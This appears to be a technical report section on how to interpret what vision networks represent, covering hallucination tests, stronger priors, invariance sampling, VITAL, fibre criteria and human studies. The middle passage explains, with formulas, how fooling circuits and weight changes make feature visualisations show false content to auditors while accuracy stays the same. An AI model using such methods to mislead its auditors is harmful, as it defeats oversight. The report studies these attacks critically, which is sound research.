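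Iagaru and colleagues offer two tests for hallucination. One searches a collection of real images for the two that fit y and are farthest apart. Any decoder's worst error is at least half the distance between them. This test works for nonlinear f, so one could use it to look for two very different photographs that a network represents almost identically. Such pairs are hard to find. A collection of more than 16,500 brain scans contained no suitable pair, and the search worked on 179 satellite images only after the team cut them into roughly 100,000 small patches. Patches would suit early layers, whose units respond to small areas, but not a layer that summarises the whole image.

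The other test determines whether a detail could be missing or invented. It removes the part of the detail that the scanner can measure, pastes the rest into a reconstruction, and checks whether the result still looks real. In brain scans made with an eighth of the usual measurements, a cyst still looked realistic after this treatment, and the decoder's reconstruction of the altered scan left it out. A larger mass came out badly distorted because the scanner measures part of it, so no decoder that fits the measurements could have invented it. The test needs a linear f because it relies on a null space that is the same for every image. For a network, one could paste a detail into a photograph, adjust the pixels until the image re-encodes to the original z, and see whether the detail survives.

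### The same target under stronger priors

Changing the prior while keeping the target fixed shows more directly what the prior contributes. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment*, using a model that predicts image features from EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, recorded while people look at photographs. They searched for images with the predicted features in three ways: by changing pixels directly, by using the deep image prior, and by guiding a diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

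Stronger priors made the pictures more natural but could also change the object's identity, pose or layout. One reconstruction showed a dalmatian with stripes. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator follows the brain prediction instead of restoring the original photograph. That seems right, since a generator relying on its training data would presumably have drawn spots. However, the comparison covers four photographs and one person. The team chose the four from eight that the model had already identified correctly, partly because another set of features gave good pictures for them. The results therefore illustrate the prior's effect but don't measure its usual size.

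In a control experiment in the same work, Li and colleagues measured the generator's contribution by shuffling the predictions, so that the generator received features for the wrong photograph. They then scored the results against the original targets. The identification score in the table is how often a reconstruction's CLIP features match its own photograph better than another one, where chance is 0.5.

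| Measure | Correct predictions | Shuffled predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Identification with CLIP | 0.830 | 0.491 |
| Structural similarity | 0.454 | 0.400 |
| Pixel correlation | 0.277 | 0.112 |

The identification score clearly depends on the brain data, but most of the structural similarity does not, because a generated picture resembles a photograph almost as much when it depicts a different one. A paper that reported 0.454 without the shuffled score would give a much too favourable impression.

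Comparing a picture with its target throughout generation doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates each step of such a method into an update from the diffusion model and a correction towards the measurement. The update can add something, such as part of a pair of glasses on a blurred face, and the correction is unlikely to remove it if the blur would have hidden it. Shirahama and colleagues' guided diffusion combines the same two influences, with a network's features in place of the measurement.

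Jin and colleagues make the update more conservative by evaluating the diffusion model at a slightly shifted image and applying the resulting change to the original one. When they used this to fill in a large missing square in photographs of faces, human raters preferred the new version in 91.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The new version presumably adds fewer arbitrary details, but it can't recover what was in the square.

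For a doctor, every invented detail in an image is a fault, but someone studying invariance can learn from invented details that differ between samples, because they show what z does not determine. An invented detail that appears in every sample is misleading, because it can be mistaken for something z does determine.

### Variation that never appears

Suppose a generator for the three-pixel network, given z = (3, 5), returns (t, 3 − t, 5) with t spread evenly between 1.5 and 2. Every picture is natural and passes the re-encoding check exactly. But the second pixel never falls below 1, although (3, 0, 5) has the same representation. A reader who applies the usual rule, that features shared by all the samples come from z, would wrongly conclude that z guarantees a fairly bright second pixel.

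The variance of the first pixel is also 0.021 among these samples, compared with 0.1875 on the full natural fibre, so the network appears to ignore only a ninth of the variation it actually ignores. The samples span a distance of 0.71, less than half of D, so the theorem on hallucination applies. If the original was (3, 0, 5), every sample adds brightness that the original lacked.

Drawing more samples can't rule out an invariance that the samples don't show. If none of 250 samples shows a face in profile, we can be about 95% confident that the generator draws profiles less than 1.2% of the time, but the network might still treat profiles and frontal views alike. Random draws would almost never have produced the attacked cat photograph of Rombach and colleagues, for example, even though the network treated it like the images they did produce.

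Variation that appears in the samples and survives re-encoding is good evidence that the network ignores it, but missing variation is only weak evidence that the network responds to it. The glasses in FaceNet's samples are an exception, because a generator that missed rare cases would have left the glasses out.

One way to check coverage is to find a real photograph with the same representation and measure how close the samples come to it. In the example, (2.9, 0.1, 5) is 1.27 from the nearest sample, which is farther than any two samples are from each other. Another way is to search for an image that re-encodes to z but differs as much as possible from the existing samples, much as Stretch-and-Squeeze does for a single unit.

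Another useful check would be a positive control: put a layer that turns images grey in front of the network, so that the combination certainly ignores hue, and train the sampler on that combination. Samples from a photograph of a car should then show cars in many colours. If the cars are all the same colour, the sampler is at fault.

### Visualisations that can be faked

Most pictures of single units come from activation maximisation and look little like photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks that respond differently to photographs and visualisations. They added a "fooling circuit" to Inception-V1, an older convolutional classifier.

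Let F be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and D that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. E is the output of a small added classifier, 1 for photographs and 0 for images made by the visualisation method. The circuit combines them as follows, with k a large constant:

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C.

If k = 100, a photograph of feathers with F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1 gives B = 0 and C = 8, so A is 8, the same as the original feather unit. During visualisation E is 0, which makes C zero and A equal to D. The search then receives gradients only from the doughnut unit and draws a doughnut.

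Geirhos and colleagues used a classifier to tell photographs from the images produced while searching for a visualisation. This is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time on new images. With circuits that used this classifier, they could make a unit's visualisation look like the Mona Lisa. With a circuit for every unit in the last layer, they could also shuffle the visualisations of all the classes, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

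A second attack, which needs no classifier, exploits the fact that visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added a component that outputs nothing until the activation exceeds the highest level they had seen with photographs. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then looked almost the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

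Both attacks require control of the network and assume that the auditor uses a fixed visualisation method. A company that wanted to hide something from a regulator might meet both conditions, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an outside auditor shouldn't rely on these pictures. An auditor could look for an extra circuit, but later attacks don't need one. Dilyara Bareeva and colleagues' *Gradient Slingshots* (2024) changes a unit's visualisation by adjusting the network's weights, without altering its architecture. Looking at the photographs that most activate a unit is a sensible second check, though Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and colleagues showing that an attacker can manipulate those as well.

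The same trick should work on methods that search for images on the fibre starting from noise. A search for an image that matches unit A's response to feathers could end at a picture of a doughnut. That picture would be on A's fibre, because the altered unit responds to it as it does to feathers. It would mislead only someone who took it to show how the unit responds to photographs.

### Whether ordinary networks process them differently

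Most networks contain no fooling circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They passed the visualisation for each class through the network and used a rank correlation to compare the activations it produced at every layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes.

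The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. So at most layers, the visualisation for cats was no more like a cat photograph than a picture of a pizza would be. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

Some difference in early layers is harmless, since a drawing can show a cat without the colours and fine texture of a photograph. Differences in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because other researchers describe those layers as responding to parts of objects. But the correlation covers every unit in a layer, so a picture that exaggerated the most important feature and left out everything else would also score badly, even if the network relied on that feature in photographs. Removing the feature from real photographs and measuring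 the change in the unit's activation would show whether the network relies on it.

Model metamers are made to match one layer, so they always pass the comparison there, and also at later layers if no connection bypasses the matched one. Only the results at earlier layers are informative. Pictures from a diffusion model would probably do better than either, because they resemble photographs. A strong prior makes it more likely that the network processes a picture as it would a photograph, but it also worsens the first problem, because details in the picture are more likely to come from the prior.

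### What one extreme image can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a visualisation method could guarantee if it worked perfectly. They assume we know which images excite a unit most and least, and the activation for each, and want to predict the unit's activation for any other image. Guessing halfway between the highest and lowest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even if we know the network was trained to minimise its error on data. They also prove that no rule can always correctly predict whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

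Even a linear unit can show why. Take two units with pixel values between 0 and 1:

a(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

b(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

The functions a and b both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. But for the image (1, 0), a gives 0.9 and b gives 0.1.

The proof concerns the worst case, and real units may respond much more predictably. It also covers methods that return only the extremes. A varied set of images that excite the unit would add information, and in this example a third image, (1, 0), would be enough to tell a from b. But for an arbitrary network, no finite set of images could determine a unit's response to all the others. Geirhos and colleagues suggest either designing networks with more restricted structure or abandoning activation maximisation.

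VITAL takes the second route, although Görgün and colleagues don't present it as a reply to these results. It adjusts a new image until the activations in each channel have a similar distribution to those of a set of real images, such as photographs of one class. Matching the distribution, rather than maximising an activation, removes repetitive patterns because they would produce too many high activations. For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit.

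VITAL's pictures are far easier to recognise than those from MACO, a leading activation-maximisation method. CLIP named the correct class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures from a ResNet-50, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. But in its basic form for class units, VITAL's loss contains no term for the unit itself, and the class affects the pictures only through the choice of photographs. Swapping two units in the last layer would leave the pictures unchanged, so this version resists the fooling circuit only because it doesn't use the unit that the circuit alters. A clear picture of a dog may also reflect the dog photographs more than anything the network has learned about dogs. The version with contribution estimates does depend on the chosen unit, so it is the better candidate for the path comparison. That comparison would still favour VITAL, because it matches intermediate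 activations directly.

### A layer and the whole model

An accurate picture of one layer's invariances may still say little about the model's behaviour. Let h be the part of a model that computes the representation and c the part that turns it into a prediction. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, adds any extra quantity q(x) to the representation and makes the second part ignore it:

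h*(x) = (h(x), q(x)),  c*(u, v) = c(u).

Two models can make exactly the same predictions even though their representations have different invariances. In the three-pixel network, the representation (x₁ + x₂, x₃) is the same for every image on the line through (2, 1, 5) where x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 5, so samples matched to it would vary. If we add x₁ − x₂ as a third output, the representation determines the image completely, and the samples would all be identical. If the prediction is the sum of the first two outputs and ignores the third, both models predict 8 for every image on that line.

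By Sevetlidis's criterion, predictions reveal a property of the representation only if every allowed pair of h and c that gives those predictions has the same property. (He calls this set of pairs a fibre, a word this report has so far used for sets of images.) Invariance meets the criterion if c always gives different predictions for different representations, because any change in the representation then changes the output. Ordinary classifiers don't necessarily meet this condition, since their last layer usually has a null space.

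Sevetlidis illustrated this point on real data by adding information about image transformations to a CIFAR-10 classifier's representation. A separate classifier could then identify the transformation from the representation 79.1% of the time, up from 59.5%, while the CIFAR-10 classifier's predictions all stayed the same.

That example is artificial, but training can also produce networks with similar accuracy and different representations. Sevetlidis trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background often but not always matches the bird. The table gives averages over ten runs. The second column shows how well a linear classifier could predict the background from the representation, and the last shows accuracy on the bird-background combination that the network handled worst.

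| Training | Overall accuracy | Background readable | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 59.0% |
| Narrow bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% | 55.2% |
| Penalty for responding to image alterations | 89.0% | 89.3% | 63.1% |

The bottleneck made the background harder to read from the representation, but didn't make the network more reliable when the background was misleading. The worst-group figures varied by 8 to 12 points between runs, so their ranking is uncertain. Still, there is no sign that a representation with less background information gives a more robust classifier.

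Later layers can discard information that an earlier layer keeps, so a claim about the network's behaviour needs a measurement of the final output as well as a picture of the layer.

### Whether the pictures help people

One way to test whether a visualisation helps people understand a network is to ask them to predict how the network will respond to new images. In 2021, Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly excite a unit, then asked which of two new photographs would also excite it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic visualisations and 92% after seeing photographs found by a simple search through a collection.

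In a harder test the same year, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed people a photograph with part of it covered in one of two places and asked which covering would change a unit's activation more. People scored about 60% without visualisations and about 67% with synthetic ones. Photographs that excited the unit helped about as much. In 2023, Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel extended the comparison to nine networks and found that none of the newer ones was easier to interpret than Inception-V1.

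The 58 participants in VITAL's study rated how well its pictures matched a class name or a set of photographs, and described other pictures in their own words. Their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the true class than their descriptions of pictures from competing methods. This shows that VITAL's pictures are easier to recognise, but not that people who see them can predict what the network will do. A picture that draws heavily on real photographs could be easy to recognise without helping people make those predictions.

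These studies concern what excites a unit or represents a class, but a similar design would suit pictures of invariance. People could look at ten samples from one representation, then see two altered versions of the original photograph and choose the one whose representation is closer to the original's. A control group would instead look at ordinary photographs with similar representations.

### What a careful study should report

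Suppose a study uses sampled pictures to claim that the last layer of a face recogniser ignores pose. Its report should include:

- **The layer and its connections.** If a skip connection carries pose around the layer, the claim doesn't extend to later layers.
- **Re-encoding distances for every picture.** These need a scale, such as the distance between two photographs of the same person and the distance to the nearest photograph of someone else. Rank alone isn't enough, as the comparison of two diffusion decoders showed.
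- **The prior and its training data.** The same targets should go through at least one weaker prior, and shuffled targets through the main one. If faces turn just as much when the generator receives the wrong representation, the variation is no evidence about pose until re-encoding confirms it.
- **The number of samples and how the authors chose the ones they show.** A search for real photographs with nearly the same representation would indicate whether the samples miss large turns of the head.
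- **A direct test on photographs.** The authors can photograph people at known angles, measure how far each turn moves the representation, and check whether a linear classifier can recover the angle.
- **The effect on the final decision.** For a face recogniser, this is how often turning the head changes whether the system accepts two photographs as the same person.
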